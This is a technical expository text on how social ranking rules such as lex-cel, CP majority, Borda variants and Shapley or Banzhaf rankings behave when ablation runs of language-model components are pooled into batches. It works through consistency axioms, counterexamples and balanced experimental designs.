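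Lex-cel and its dual can rank the same components in opposite orders. In the three-component example, the only non-empty coalition that scores 0 is {1}, so dual lex-cel puts component 1 last, as the Shapley value does, while lex-cel puts it first. A researcher who accepts all four axioms still has to decide whether the best or the worst coalitions should matter most.

Someone who wants coalition size to matter can keep consistency and give up weak coalitional anonymity. Suzuki and Horita describe a version of lex-cel that breaks ties in favour of the component that reaches a class in a smaller coalition, and show that it satisfies the other three axioms.

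### Why CP majority fails

Pooling two batches can create CP comparisons that neither batch contained. In Suzuki and Horita's counterexample, the first batch has {1} and {1, 3} tied above {1, 2}, and the second has {2} and {2, 3} tied above {1, 2, 3}. Neither batch has a CP comparison between components 1 and 2, so CP majority ties them in both. If {1} and {1, 3} score higher than {2} and {2, 3}, component 1 wins two comparisons in the pooled ranking, although consistency requires a tie.

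It is debatable whether this counts against CP majority or against the axiom. Unlike either batch alone, the pooled runs show what happens when component 1 replaces component 2 and everything else stays the same. Most researchers would want to use that evidence.

Csató (2015) discusses a similar problem for tournaments in which some matches are missing. There, consistency is closely linked to an axiom called independence of irrelevant comparisons. This axiom is unattractive when players have faced different opponents, because a win counts for more against a strong opponent, and an opponent's strength is judged from its other matches. Similarly, two heads tested alongside different components are hard to compare from their own runs alone.

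Dividing the runs by coalition size avoids the problem for CP majority. The two coalitions in a CP comparison always have the same size, so if no size occurs in both batches, pooling creates no new comparisons. The votes from the two batches then add up, so a component that wins in both also wins overall. For example, a researcher could safely pool single ablations with runs that remove two components at a time.

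### Three weaker versions

Full consistency is demanding because it covers every way of pooling two rankings. *Consistencies in Social Ranking* (Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti, 2026) defines three weaker axioms, each covering only one way of pooling. Suppose the first batch is ranked {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} from best to worst, and in the second {1} is ranked above {2}.

| Way of pooling | Best class | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
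|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1} | {2} |
| Top-aligned | {1, 2} and {1} | {1, 3} and {2} | {2, 3} | | |
| Bottom-aligned | {1, 2} | {1, 3} and {1} | {2, 3} and {2} | | |

Concatenation puts the whole first batch above the second. This ordering is common in ablation, where models with one head missing usually do much better than models with one head left. Top-aligned pooling treats the best coalitions of each batch as equal, then the second-best, and so on. It might suit two teams that used different tests and can't compare their scores directly. Bottom-aligned pooling starts by treating the worst coalitions of each batch as equal and works upwards, which makes more sense if the worst models in both batches perform at chance level.

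Concatenation consistency, top-aligned consistency and bottom-aligned consistency each impose the same two conditions as before, but only for their own way of pooling. They also cover components that don't appear in one of the batches. Suzuki and colleagues test several rules, three of which the earlier sections have not described:

- Sign lex-cel is lex-cel with yes-or-no answers. It records only whether a component appears in a class, not how often.
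- Anti-plurality ranks components by how rarely they appear in the worst class.
- The intersection initial segment rule starts at the best class and counts how many classes in a row have the component in every coalition.

| Rule | Concatenation | Top-aligned | Bottom-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex-cel | yes | yes | yes |
| Sign lex-cel | yes | no | no |
| Plurality | no | yes | no |
| Anti-plurality | no | no | yes |
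| Intersection initial segment | no | no | no |
| CP majority | no | no | no |

A small example shows several of these failures. Suppose the first batch ranks {1, 2} above {3}, and the second contains only {1}. Plurality ties components 1 and 2 in the first batch and puts 1 ahead in the second, so it should put 1 ahead overall. It does so under top-aligned pooling, where {1, 2} and {1} share the best class. Under the other two types of pooling, {1, 2} is alone at the top, so components 1 and 2 tie.

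Sign lex-cel also ties the two components in the first batch and ranks component 1 higher in the second. With concatenation, component 1 is the only one in the bottom class, so it ranks higher. With top-aligned pooling, both components appear in the best class and neither appears in the other class, so they tie. A similar example, with only {1, 2} in one batch and only {1} in the other, shows that sign lex-cel fails bottom-aligned consistency.

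CP majority fails all three versions on another pair of batches. In one batch, {1} ranks above {1, 2, 3}, and in the other, {3} ranks above {2}. Components 1 and 2 tie in both because {1} and {2} are in different batches. But {1} ranks above {2} in all three pooled rankings, so CP majority ranks component 1 above component 2 in each.

### When agreement on a winner is lost

Suzuki and colleagues show that plurality and the intersection initial segment rule fail under concatenation only when components i and j tie in the upper batch and the lower batch ranks one above the other. If both batches rank i above j, the pooled ranking does too.

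CP majority doesn't have even this much stability with four or more components. Consider these two batches, with the first scoring higher throughout:

| Batch | Better class | Worse class |
|---|---|---|
| First | {1} | {2}, {2, 4}, {2, 3, 4} |
| Second | {1, 3} | {2, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 3, 4} |

Each batch has one CP comparison between components 1 and 2, and component 1 wins both. Pooling the batches adds two more comparisons, which component 2 wins because {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} are in the upper batch while {1, 4} and {1, 3, 4} are in the lower one. The components therefore tie with two wins each. With a fifth component, we can add {2, 5} to the first batch's worse class and {1, 5} to the second batch's worse class. Component 1 still wins in each batch, but component 2 now wins overall by three comparisons to two.

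The new comparisons can arise because these batches mix coalition sizes. Random ablation designs usually mix sizes too, so a researcher using CP majority on such data should recompute the ranking from all the runs rather than combine the rankings from separate batches.

### What singles out each rule

Suzuki and colleagues also prove which combinations of axioms leave only one possible rule. Apart from neutrality and weak coalitional anonymity, they use the following conditions:

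- All indifferent, all winners: if all the evaluated coalitions tie, then so do all the components that appear in at least one of them, and these rank above any component that appears in none.
- Weak union very important person: if there are only two classes, a component that appears in the better class ranks above one that doesn't.
- Tops-only: the ranking depends only on the best class.
- Independence of added worst sets: new coalitions that rank below all the existing ones never change a strict order between two components.

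| Rule | Consistency axioms | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign lex-cel | concatenation | neutrality; all indifferent, all winners; independence of added worst sets |
| Plurality | top-aligned | neutrality; weak coalitional anonymity; weak union very important person; tops-only |
| Lex-cel | concatenation and top-aligned | neutrality; weak coalitional anonymity; weak union very important person; independence of added worst sets |

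The last theorem characterizes lex-cel but not its dual, which violates independence of added worst sets. Dual lex-cel compares components on the worst class first, so a new worst class can reverse an existing ranking. Because lex-cel uses that class last, once it ranks i above j, runs that score below all the earlier ones can't reverse the order.

Sign lex-cel reverses the lex-cel ranking in the three-component example. All three components appear in some coalition that scores 10, so they tie in the best class. Components 2 and 3 also appear in coalitions that score 7, but component 1 doesn't, so component 1 comes last. Suzuki and colleagues defend the rule for cases where reaching a class once is an achievement in itself, such as publishing in a top journal.

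The usefulness of sign lex-cel for ablation depends on the measure. If no two coalitions tie, every count is 0 or 1 and sign lex-cel is identical to lex-cel. If the measure is coarse and each class contains many coalitions, almost every head appears in almost every class, so sign lex-cel ties nearly all the heads.

Each axiom in these theorems is necessary. For example, split lex-cel, which gives each member of a coalition of k components a credit of 1/k instead of 1, satisfies every axiom in the lex-cel theorem except weak coalitional anonymity. It is another option for researchers who want coalition size to matter.

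*Independence Axioms in Social Ranking* (Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti, 2025) characterises lex-cel and plurality without a consistency axiom, using instead axioms that make the ranking independent of inessential changes in the data.

### Splitting the worst class

When all coalitions are ranked, lex-cel satisfies independence of the worst set, which means that if i ranks strictly above j, splitting the worst class into several classes doesn't change that. Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti used this axiom in their original characterisation of lex-cel, and *Desirability and social rankings* lists it among the axioms that separate lex-cel from CP majority.

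Lex-cel loses this property when some coalitions are missing. Suzuki and colleagues prove this with an example of three components and four evaluated coalitions. At first, {3} ranks above {1}, {1, 3} and {2}, which tie. Then {2} moves ahead of {1} and {1, 3}.

| Component | Before: best class | Before: worst class | After: best class | After: second class | After: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
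| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the split, neither component appears in the best class, and component 1 ranks higher because it appears twice in the worst class and component 2 appears once. After the split, component 2 ranks higher because it appears more often in the second class, so the remaining classes are not compared.

This could easily happen in an ablation study. Suppose a test with 50 questions gives {1}, {1, 3} and {2} the same low accuracy, and a longer test then shows that {2} is slightly better than the other two. Components 1 and 2 swap places in the ranking, although nothing else has changed. The first ranking put component 1 ahead only because it was in one more of the low-accuracy runs.

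Splitting the worst class can reverse the order of i and j only if they appear in different numbers of evaluated coalitions. Suppose they appear in the same number, and lex-cel ranks i strictly above j. Their counts must then differ in some class better than the worst, because a difference in the worst class alone would make their totals unequal. The best class in which they differ decides the order, and splitting the worst class does not affect it. If lex-cel ranks i and j equally, splitting the worst class can still break the tie.

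So the problem can't occur when the evaluated set is balanced, meaning that every component belongs to the same number of coalitions. The set of all coalitions is balanced because each component appears in $2^{n-1}$ of them, so the property holds there. The set in the example isn't balanced, since component 1 appears twice and component 2 once. For a single pair of components, it is enough that those two appear equally often. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé, 2026) defines this condition for coalitional rankings.

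Some ablation designs are balanced automatically. If a researcher removes each head of GPT-2 small in turn, every head is intact in 143 of the 144 runs. Random designs are usually unbalanced. If each head is intact with probability 1/2 in each of 1,000 runs, the number of runs in which a given head is intact has a standard deviation of about 16. One remedy is to pair each coalition S with its complement, the coalition of all components outside S, so that every component is intact in exactly one run of each pair.

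Balance also removes a bias in lex-cel. When {1, 2} scores above {1} and nothing else has been run, lex-cel ranks component 1 above component 2 because component 1 appears in an extra run, however badly that run went. On a balanced set, no component can gain from being in more runs than another. However, the 2024 theorem relies on this unbalanced case to narrow the rules down to lex-cel and its dual, so it doesn't establish whether other rules would qualify if researchers used only balanced sets.

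### Batches that disagree

Consistency applies only when the batches agree. If i ranks above j in one batch and below j in the other, any pooled order of the two satisfies the axiom.

The three-component example shows how easily this can happen. Divide its coalitions into those with one component and those with two:

| Rule | One-component coalitions | Two-component coalitions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
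| Lex-cel | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 | 1, then 2 and 3 tied | 1, then 2 and 3 tied |
| Dual lex-cel | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 | 1, then 2 and 3 tied | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |
| CP majority | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 | 1, then 2 and 3 tied | all tied |

The three rules agree on each batch but disagree when the batches are combined. These results are all compatible with consistency, which here requires only that components 2 and 3 tie.

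The disagreement arises because components 2 and 3 are redundant. Backup components are common in language models, so batches with many heads on and batches with few heads on may often rank the same pair differently.

When two batches disagree, lex-cel follows the one whose deciding class ranks higher in the pooled ranking. Here that is the batch of two-component coalitions, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} score 10 and nothing in the other batch scores above 7. If the single components had scored 11 instead of 7, lex-cel would have followed the other batch. In ablation, the batch with more components intact usually has the higher scores, so lex-cel will mostly follow the runs closest to the intact model.

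Even so, researchers can use consistency as a check by ranking the components separately in each batch and listing the pairs on which all the batches agree. Under lex-cel, pooling the batches can't change the order within those pairs. The order within the remaining pairs depends on the rule and on how the batches' scores compare.

### Several metrics or tasks at once

The discussion so far has assumed one coalitional ranking, even when it was split into parts. An ablation study often produces several, for instance one for accuracy and one for log-probability, or one for each task. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (Suzuki, 2026) studies rules that combine a list of coalitional rankings into one comparison of the components. The rankings may cover different coalitions, and all count equally.

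A list can be combined or divided in more ways than a single ranking, and Suzuki defines a family of axioms for each of three:

- Cut: suppose a hard test ranks the strong coalitions down to some coalition S, and an easy test ranks S and the weaker ones. Replacing the two rankings with a single one, joined at S, doesn't change how the components rank. (The coalitions at the join are the only ones that the two rankings may share.)
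- Consistency: this extends the 2024 axiom. Divide the coalitions into two batches, each with its own list of rankings. If both lists favour i, so must any list that results from pooling them.
- Union consistency: divide the tasks instead. If i does at least as well as j on the arithmetic tasks and on the translation tasks, it does at least as well on all of them, and strictly better if it was strictly better on either group.

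Union consistency is the closest to the voting axiom, because combining two lists doesn't change any ranking in them. It has a drawback when the rankings are repeated samples. A list that contains the same ranking twice must give the same result as a list that contains it once, so a rule can't keep two components tied until there is enough evidence to separate them.

These axioms are hard to satisfy together. The table uses some further conditions. A rule extends lex-cel if it gives the lex-cel ranking whenever the list has only one entry. The weak version of the cut axiom applies only if the two rankings share a whole class. A coalition is neutral if it contains both i and j or neither, and a ranking is symmetric if it stays the same when i and j swap names.

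| Axioms | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Cut, consistency, neutrality | only the rule that ties everyone |
| Cut, union consistency, neutrality | only the rule that ties everyone |
| Consistency, union consistency, extends lex-cel | none |
| Weak cut, extends lex-cel, positions of neutral coalitions don't matter | none |
| Consistency, extends lex-cel, symmetric rankings don't matter | none |
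| Union consistency, extends lex-cel, positions of neutral coalitions don't matter, no cycles of three | none |

To prove the fourth result, suppose the only ranking is {1}, {3}, {2} from best to worst, so lex-cel puts component 1 above component 2. We cut this ranking at {3} into two, {1} above {3} and {3} above {2}. Since {3} contains neither component 1 nor component 2, we can move it to the other end of each, which gives {3} above {1} and {2} above {3}. Joining these at {3} gives {2}, {3}, {1}. None of these steps should have changed the order of components 1 and 2, but lex-cel now puts component 2 above component 1.

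For the fifth result, suppose one batch measures only {1} on task A and only {2} on task B, and another batch does the reverse. Since all tasks count equally, a rule must rank components 1 and 2 the same way in both batches. If it puts component 1 at least as high as component 2, consistency requires the same when the batches are pooled. But suppose {2} beats {1} on task A and they tie on task B. The tie means task B doesn't affect the ranking, and lex-cel on task A alone puts component 2 first, which is a contradiction. If the rule instead puts component 2 at least as high in both batches, reversing the scores on task A gives the same contradiction.

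The sixth result resembles Arrow's theorem, which shows that a voting system can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few reasonable conditions only if one voter dictates the result. Here, no single ranking can dictate the result because all the rankings count equally.

### The Pareto-extension solution

Suzuki proposes a rule, Pareto-extension lex-cel, that satisfies weaker versions of consistency and union consistency. It applies lex-cel to each ranking separately, then puts i above j if i is at least as high in every result and strictly higher in at least one. If this puts neither above the other, they tie. The weaker axioms require only that if i is strictly above j in both parts, it is strictly above j in the whole. Pareto-extension lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies both weaker axioms, extends lex-cel, ignores symmetric rankings and satisfies weak coalitional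 anonymity.

An example with two tasks shows what the weakening gives up. In the first batch, {1} beats {2} on task A and loses to it on task B. In the second batch, {1, 3} loses to {2, 3} on task A and beats it on task B. Components 1 and 2 tie in both batches. Suppose the pooled results are these:

- Task A: {1}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2}, from best to worst.
- Task B: {2} and {1, 3} tied above {1} and {2, 3}.

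Lex-cel ranks component 1 ahead of the other component on task A and ties them on task B, so component 1 ranks ahead overall. Full consistency would require a tie overall.

Ties under Pareto-extension lex-cel also aren't always transitive, so the result may not be a ranking. If one task ranks three heads 3, 2, 1 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, then head 3 beats head 2, but head 1 ties with both. The strict comparisons never form a cycle, so the result is better read as a list of comparisons on which all tasks agree. This list can be short. If ten tasks gave unrelated rankings without ties, only about one pair in 512 would be in the same order in all ten.

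Majority lex-cel separates many more pairs, since it puts i above j if more tasks favour i than j. It can produce cycles, as in ordinary majority voting, and it fails even the weaker version of consistency. Suzuki gives an example with three tasks:

| Task | First batch | Second batch | Pooled, best to worst | Ahead when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1} above {2} | {1, 3} above {2, 3} | {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1}, {2} | 1 |
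| B | {1} above {2} | {2, 3} above {1, 3} | {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1}, {2} | 2 |
| C | {2} above {1} | {1, 3} above {2, 3} | {2}, {1}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 2 |

Component 1 wins on two of the three tasks in each batch, but component 2 wins on two of the three when the batches are pooled. This happens because the batches disagree on tasks B and C, and on each of these tasks the batch that favours component 2 has the higher scores.

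Requiring a larger majority only partly helps. Suppose one head beats another only if it wins on more than a fixed share of the tasks, set somewhere between two-thirds and 100%, exclusive. Cycles of three then can't occur, but head 1 can still beat head 2 and head 2 beat head 3 while heads 1 and 3 tie.

Absolute lex-cel counts how often each component appears in the best classes of all the tasks, then in the second-best classes, and so on, and compares the totals as lex-cel does. It always produces a ranking, but coalitions that contain neither of the two components being compared can affect the outcome. Suppose the order from best to worst is {3}, {1}, {2} on task A and {2}, {1} on task B. Component 2 appears in one best class and component 1 in none, so component 2 ranks higher. If {3} drops to the bottom on task A, components 1 and 2 each appear in one best class and one second-best class,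 so they tie.

Ablation researchers can avoid these choices by averaging each coalition's scores over the tasks and applying lex-cel to the resulting ranking of coalitions. However, this ranking depends on the scale of each task's scores. A task measured in log-probability can outweigh several measured in accuracy, and a rule that uses only the order of the coalitions, such as lex-cel, cannot correct for this.

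## Whether the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings stay consistent

Lex-cel is consistent when researchers pool batches of runs, but it ignores how much better one coalition is than another. The Shapley and Banzhaf values use these margins, but researchers have to adapt the formulas when they have evaluated only some of the coalitions. They can sum the available CP comparisons, sum the values of the coalitions that contain each component, or average those values. All three methods give the exact ranking when no coalition is missing. When some are missing, only the sum of values is always consistent, and it can favour components just because they appear in many runs.

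### Two other properties called consistency

The literature on the Shapley value also uses the word "consistency" for two properties that have nothing to do with pooling batches.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced one of them in 1989. It concerns games with fewer players, not fewer coalitions. Suppose we want to score only the components in a set T, and treat the remaining components, L, as always available. A coalition S of components from T can use everything in L, but we subtract the scores that the components in L would get if everything outside S and L were ablated for good:

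$$v_T(S) = v(S \cup L) - \sum_{k \in L} \phi_k(S \cup L)$$

Here φ_k(S ∪ L) is the score of k in the game whose only players are the components in S ∪ L. A rule has the property if every component in T gets the same score in the reduced game as in the original.

In the three-component example, let T contain components 1 and 2, and let L contain component 3. Component 3's Shapley value is 8.5 when only components 1 and 3 are in the game, 3.5 when only 2 and 3 are, and 4 in the full game. The reduced game's values are therefore 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 for {1}, 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 for {2} and 10 − 4 = 6 for {1, 2}. In the reduced game, components 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 2 and 4, the same as in the full game. The Banzhaf value fails the test because components 1 and 2 get 1.875 and 3.875 in its reduced game, compared with 2.25 and 4.25 in the full game, although the gap between them is still 2.

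Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with this property that also splits the surplus equally in every two-player game. In *On linear consistency of anonymous values for TU-games*, Yanovskaya and Driessen (2002) proved that another version of the property, together with a condition on two-player games, makes the rule efficient and linear and leaves only one possible value.

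These theorems don't help a researcher who is missing some runs, because computing the reduced game requires every run. The reduced value of {1, 2} depends on component 3's score in the full game, which depends on the value of every coalition.

The other property, from the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, concerns two models. If component i contributes at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its score must be at least as high in the second. Suzuki and colleagues, in their paper on the Borda rule, give the same property for the Banzhaf value and call it strong monotonicity. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both have it because none of their weights are negative.

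Checking this condition requires evaluating every coalition in both models. The condition also doesn't restrict how two components rank relative to each other. If component 1 always adds 3 points in both models, and component 2 always adds 2 in the first and 5 in the second, component 1 keeps its score but drops below component 2.

### Summing the available comparisons

The difference between two Shapley or Banzhaf values is a weighted sum of CP comparisons. The comparison sum keeps this formula and leaves out every comparison that lacks one of its two values:

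$$\sum_{\substack{S \,:\, S \cup \{i\} \in D \\ \text{and } S \cup \{j\} \in D}} w(|S|)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr)$$

The weight w is the Shapley or Banzhaf weight of the comparison, and i ranks above j if the sum is positive. This is CP majority with margins, and it can fail in the same way. The table divides five runs from the three-component example into two batches.

| Runs | Complete comparisons of 1 and 2 | Comparison sum | Higher component |
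|---|---|---|---|
| First batch: {1}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 10 against 7 | +1.5 | 1 |
| Second batch: {2}, {1, 2} | none | 0 | tie |
| Both batches | 10 against 7, 0 against 7 | −2 | 2 |

Consistency would require component 1 to stay ahead when the batches are pooled. But {1} is in one batch and {2} is in the other, so the two can be compared only after pooling, and component 2 is seven points ahead in that comparison. With four or more components, component 1 can rank strictly higher in both batches and still rank lower in the pooled runs.

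The comparison sum is consistent if no comparison is split between batches, because the pooled sum is then the total of the two batches' sums. As with CP majority, dividing the runs by coalition size, so that all coalitions of one size are in the same batch, guarantees this. If the researcher has run every coalition, any other division splits a comparison for at least one pair of components, because repeatedly swapping one component for another can turn any coalition into any other of the same size.

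The comparison sum can also produce cycles. The six runs that give CP majority a cycle also give the comparison sum one, because each pair of components has only one comparison and the margin can't change which component wins it. Cycles are impossible if, for each size, D contains either all or none of the coalitions of that size. In that case the comparison sum with Shapley weights gives the same ranking as Willson's reduced Shapley value, so Willson's ranking is also consistent when every batch meets this condition.

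The comparison sum is useless for randomly chosen runs. Two random coalitions of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small almost never differ by a single swap, so a thousand random runs would almost certainly contain no CP comparison, and every head would tie.

### Summing the values

A second approach doesn't need matching coalitions. Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, prove that every semivalue ranks the components by a weighted sum of the values of the coalitions they belong to:

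$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{S \,:\, i \in S} q_{|S|}\, v(S)$$

For the Banzhaf ranking, every $q_s$ equals $1/2^{n-2}$. For the Shapley ranking, $q_s = (s-1)!\,(n-s-1)!/(n-1)!$ for every size $s$ below $n$. These are the only weights that reproduce the score differences in every game, except that the full coalition can have any weight because every component belongs to it.

When we subtract j's score from i's, the coalitions containing both cancel and the rest pair up into CP comparisons. In the three-component example, all the weights are 1/2. If we leave out the full coalition, component 1 gets (0 + 10 + 10)/2 = 10 and component 2 gets (7 + 10 + 7)/2 = 12. These scores give the correct difference of −2.

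The value sum applies this formula only to the coalitions in D. It is always consistent because the weights don't depend on D. A component's pooled score is therefore the sum of its scores in the two batches, so a component that leads in both must lead overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem that leaves only lex-cel and its dual, because that theorem covers rules that use only the order of the coalitions.

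The drawback is that each extra run with a positive value raises the score of every component in it, even if the run went badly. The next table adapts an example from Suzuki and colleagues and uses Banzhaf weights without their common factor.

| Component | Runs scoring 2 | Runs scoring 1 | Runs scoring 0 | Value sum | Value sum with 3 added to every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 21 |
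| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

Adding 3 to every run's result reverses the whole ranking, although the differences between runs stay the same. Component 1 moves from last to first because it appears in the most runs. Log-probabilities have the opposite bias because they are negative, so each extra run lowers a component's score.

The theorem of Bubboloni and Moretti explains the bias. Leaving a coalition out of the sum is the same as giving it a value of 0, so the value sum gives the exact Shapley or Banzhaf ranking of a game in which every missing coalition is worth 0. This is a pessimistic guess about the missing runs if 0 means chance-level accuracy, but the most optimistic guess possible if values are log-probabilities, where 0 means an answer has probability 1.

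The bias matters even for random designs, where every component appears in about the same number of runs. Suppose 1,000 runs keep each head on with probability 1/2 and have an average score of 0.5. Two heads typically differ by about 22 in the number of runs that include them, which separates their value sums by about 11. A true Banzhaf difference of 0.01 between the heads would separate the sums by only about 2.5.

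### Averaging the values

Dividing by the number of runs seems like the obvious remedy. Bubboloni and Moretti show that it also fits the Banzhaf value. A component's Banzhaf value is twice the difference between the average value of the coalitions containing it and the average value of all coalitions. In the three-component example, the coalitions with component 1 average 7.5, those with component 2 average 8.5, and all eight average 6.375. Doubling the differences gives Banzhaf values of 2.25 and 4.25. One can therefore get the Banzhaf ranking from these averages, without calculating the marginal contributions used in the usual formula.

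The value average ranks each component by the average value of the coalitions in D that contain it. (For the Shapley ranking, it is a weighted average with the weights $q_s$.) Adding a constant to every run no longer changes the order, but the ranking can now reverse when batches are pooled:

| Batch | Runs with 1 but not 2 | Runs with 2 but not 1 | Average for 1 | Average for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
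| First | one, scoring 9 | nine, scoring 8 each | 9 | 8 |
| Second | nine, scoring 2 each | one, scoring 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | ten | ten | 2.7 | 7.3 |

Component 1 leads by a point in both batches but trails by 4.6 points overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because all the runs in the first batch went well and most of them contained component 2, while most of the runs in the second batch contained component 1. This could happen in an ablation study if the first batch left most heads on and the second left only a few.

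Subtracting the average score of all runs before applying the value sum doesn't solve the problem. In the first batch the average is 8.1, so component 1 gets 0.9 and component 2 gets 8 × 9 − 8.1 × 9 = −0.9. The second batch gives the same two scores. In the pooled runs the average is 5, so component 1 gets −23 and component 2 gets +23. Subtracting a number fixed in advance would preserve consistency, but the ranking would then depend on that number.

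### Balanced batches

Both problems disappear if every component belongs to the same number of coalitions in each batch. If each component appears in m runs, adding a constant c to every value raises every value sum by cm, so the order stays the same. The averages are the sums divided by m, so under Banzhaf weights the two methods give the same ranking in each batch. They also agree on the pooled runs, which are balanced too, so the value average is as consistent as the value sum.

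Balancing the pooled runs isn't enough. In the Simpson's paradox example, components 1 and 2 have ten runs each overall, but within each batch one component has one run and the other has nine.

Under Shapley weights, each component's runs must have the same total weight, not just the same number. Pairing each coalition with its complement makes both equal across components, because the Shapley weights $q_s$ and $q_{n-s}$ are equal.

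Balance makes a ranking consistent but not necessarily correct. In the running example, the three two-component coalitions form a balanced set, with value sums of 20 for component 1 and 17 for each of the others. Component 1 therefore ranks first, although it ranks last when no coalition is missing.

### Borda scores for coalitions

Social ranking researchers have studied a close relative of the value sum that uses only the order of the coalitions. It comes from the Borda rule, an election method in which a candidate gets one point for each candidate ranked below it on a ballot. Here the coalitions get the points, and a component's score is the total for all the evaluated coalitions that contain it. Suzuki and colleagues compare four versions:

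- Class Borda: a coalition gets a point for each class below its own.
- Coalition Borda: it gets a point for each coalition ranked below it.
- Net Borda: it gets the number of coalitions below it minus the number above it.
- Swap Borda: for each coalition with i, count the higher-ranked coalitions without i. A low total is better. If there are no ties, it is the number of swaps between neighbouring coalitions that it takes to move all of i's coalitions to the top.

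They give three different results on the eight coalitions of the three-component example:

| Version | Component 1 | Components 2 and 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 6 | 6 each | all tied |
| Coalition | 15 | 14 each | 1 first |
| Net | 9 | 8 each | 1 first |
| Swap | 3 | 2 each | 1 last |

Ties between coalitions cause this disagreement. Suzuki and colleagues prove that all four versions order i and j the same way if no two coalitions tie and i and j appear equally often. Without ties, the k-th-worst coalition gets k − 1 points under both the class and coalition versions. The other two versions rescale these points and add constants, which cancel when i and j appear equally often. On a balanced set, the choice of version therefore matters for a coarse measure such as accuracy, but rarely for log-probability.

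The class, coalition and net versions are also Banzhaf rankings, because each gives the same order as the Banzhaf value of a game in which a coalition is worth its Borda points and a missing coalition is worth 0. Under class Borda the worst evaluated coalitions also get 0 points, so a missing run counts the same as one of the worst runs. Suzuki and colleagues treat this as an advantage when judging researchers, because publishing in a predatory journal should not help anyone. For ablation it is a disadvantage, because a coalition that nobody has run may be very good.

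### Why Borda scores are less consistent

A coalition's measured score stays the same when more runs are added, but its Borda points depend on which other coalitions are ranked. Suzuki and Horita prove that two forms of the Borda rule fail consistency for this reason. One is net Borda, and the other gives a coalition a point for each coalition it equals or beats, including itself.

In their example for the latter, {1} ranks above {2} and {2, 3}, which tie. Component 1 gets 3 points and component 2 gets 2 + 2 = 4, so component 2 leads. A second batch contains only {1, 2, 3}, so the two components tie there. If {1, 2, 3} ties with {1] in the pooled ranking, those two coalitions get 4 points each. Component 1 then has 4 + 4 = 8 points and component 2 has 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which violates consistency because component 2 should still lead.

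Class Borda fails full consistency too. Suppose the first batch ranks {1} first, {2} and {2, 3} tied second, and {3} last, and the second batch contains only {1, 2}. Components 1 and 2 tie in both batches. If {1, 2} scores below everything in the first batch, it forms a new bottom class in the pooled ranking, and each coalition from the first batch gains a point. Component 2 is in two of those coalitions and component 1 is in only one, so component 2 moves ahead by 4 points to 3.

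It does satisfy a weaker axiom, which Suzuki and colleagues call equi-size consistency. This axiom applies only when the batches have the same number of classes and are pooled by merging best with best, second-best with second-best and so on. Each class then keeps its position, so the class points stay the same.

The other three versions fail even this axiom. For example, coalition Borda gives components 1 and 2 four points each in a batch with {1} at the top, {2} and {2, 3} in the middle, and {3} and {3, 4} at the bottom. Suppose this batch is merged with another three-class batch, whose coalitions contain neither component, with one coalition in each of the upper two classes and two at the bottom. Component 1's coalition gains three points and each of component 2's two coalitions gains two, so component 2 now ranks higher, with 8 points to 7.

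Class Borda is the only rule that satisfies equi-size consistency, neutrality and these three axioms:

- Closeness to unanimity: if no coalitions tie and i and j appear equally often, the one that needs fewer swaps ranks higher.
- Discrete continuity: moving one coalition to a neighbouring class can make or break a tie between two components, but it can't reverse their order.
- Independence of perfunctory participation: adding a coalition to the worst class doesn't change the order of two components.

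The proof first shows that moving one of i's coalitions and one of j's down one class doesn't change the order of i and j. If i and j have equal scores, repeating this step moves all their separate coalitions into the worst class, where they no longer matter, so i and j tie. If i has a higher score, some of its coalitions remain above the worst class, so i ranks ahead of j.

Equi-size consistency is of limited use for pooling ablation runs, because the classes formed from measured scores will rarely match one to one across two batches.

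### Games built from comparisons

Bubboloni and Moretti also study the case in which the data are comparisons between coalitions instead of values. A comparison function f(S, T) measures how much better S is than T, and any comparison that nobody has made is 0. The value of a coalition is its net result against all the others:

$$F(S) = \sum_{T} \bigl(f(S,T) - f(T,S)\bigr)$$

In one of their examples, several teachers judge groups of students. Five prefer student 1 alone to the pair {2, 3}, three prefer the pair, and one prefers {2, 3} to {1, 2}. This gives {1} a value of 2, and {2, 3} and {1, 2} a value of −1 each. The Banzhaf values are 1/2, −1 and −1/2 for students 1, 2 and 3, and the Shapley values are 5/6, −2/3 and −1/6. Ablation data could take this form if people judged which of two ablated models gave the better answer.

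A game can arise from comparisons if and only if its values, including that of the empty coalition, average 0. Every other game differs from such a game by a constant, which doesn't affect any semivalue. So in principle, comparisons are enough to recover every Shapley and Banzhaf score.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank components differently when only some comparisons are available. Comparing two coalitions changes the Banzhaf scores only of components that are in exactly one of them, but it can also change the Shapley scores of components that are in both. Suppose that in the only comparison for a four-component model, {1, 2} is better than {1} by 6. Component 2 gets a Shapley value of 1, components 3 and 4 get 0, and component 1 gets −1, because single-component coalitions have twice the weight of pairs. Component 1 ranks last, below the untested components 3 and 4, even though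 it was in both coalitions. The Banzhaf value gives component 1 a score of 0, the same as components 3 and 4.

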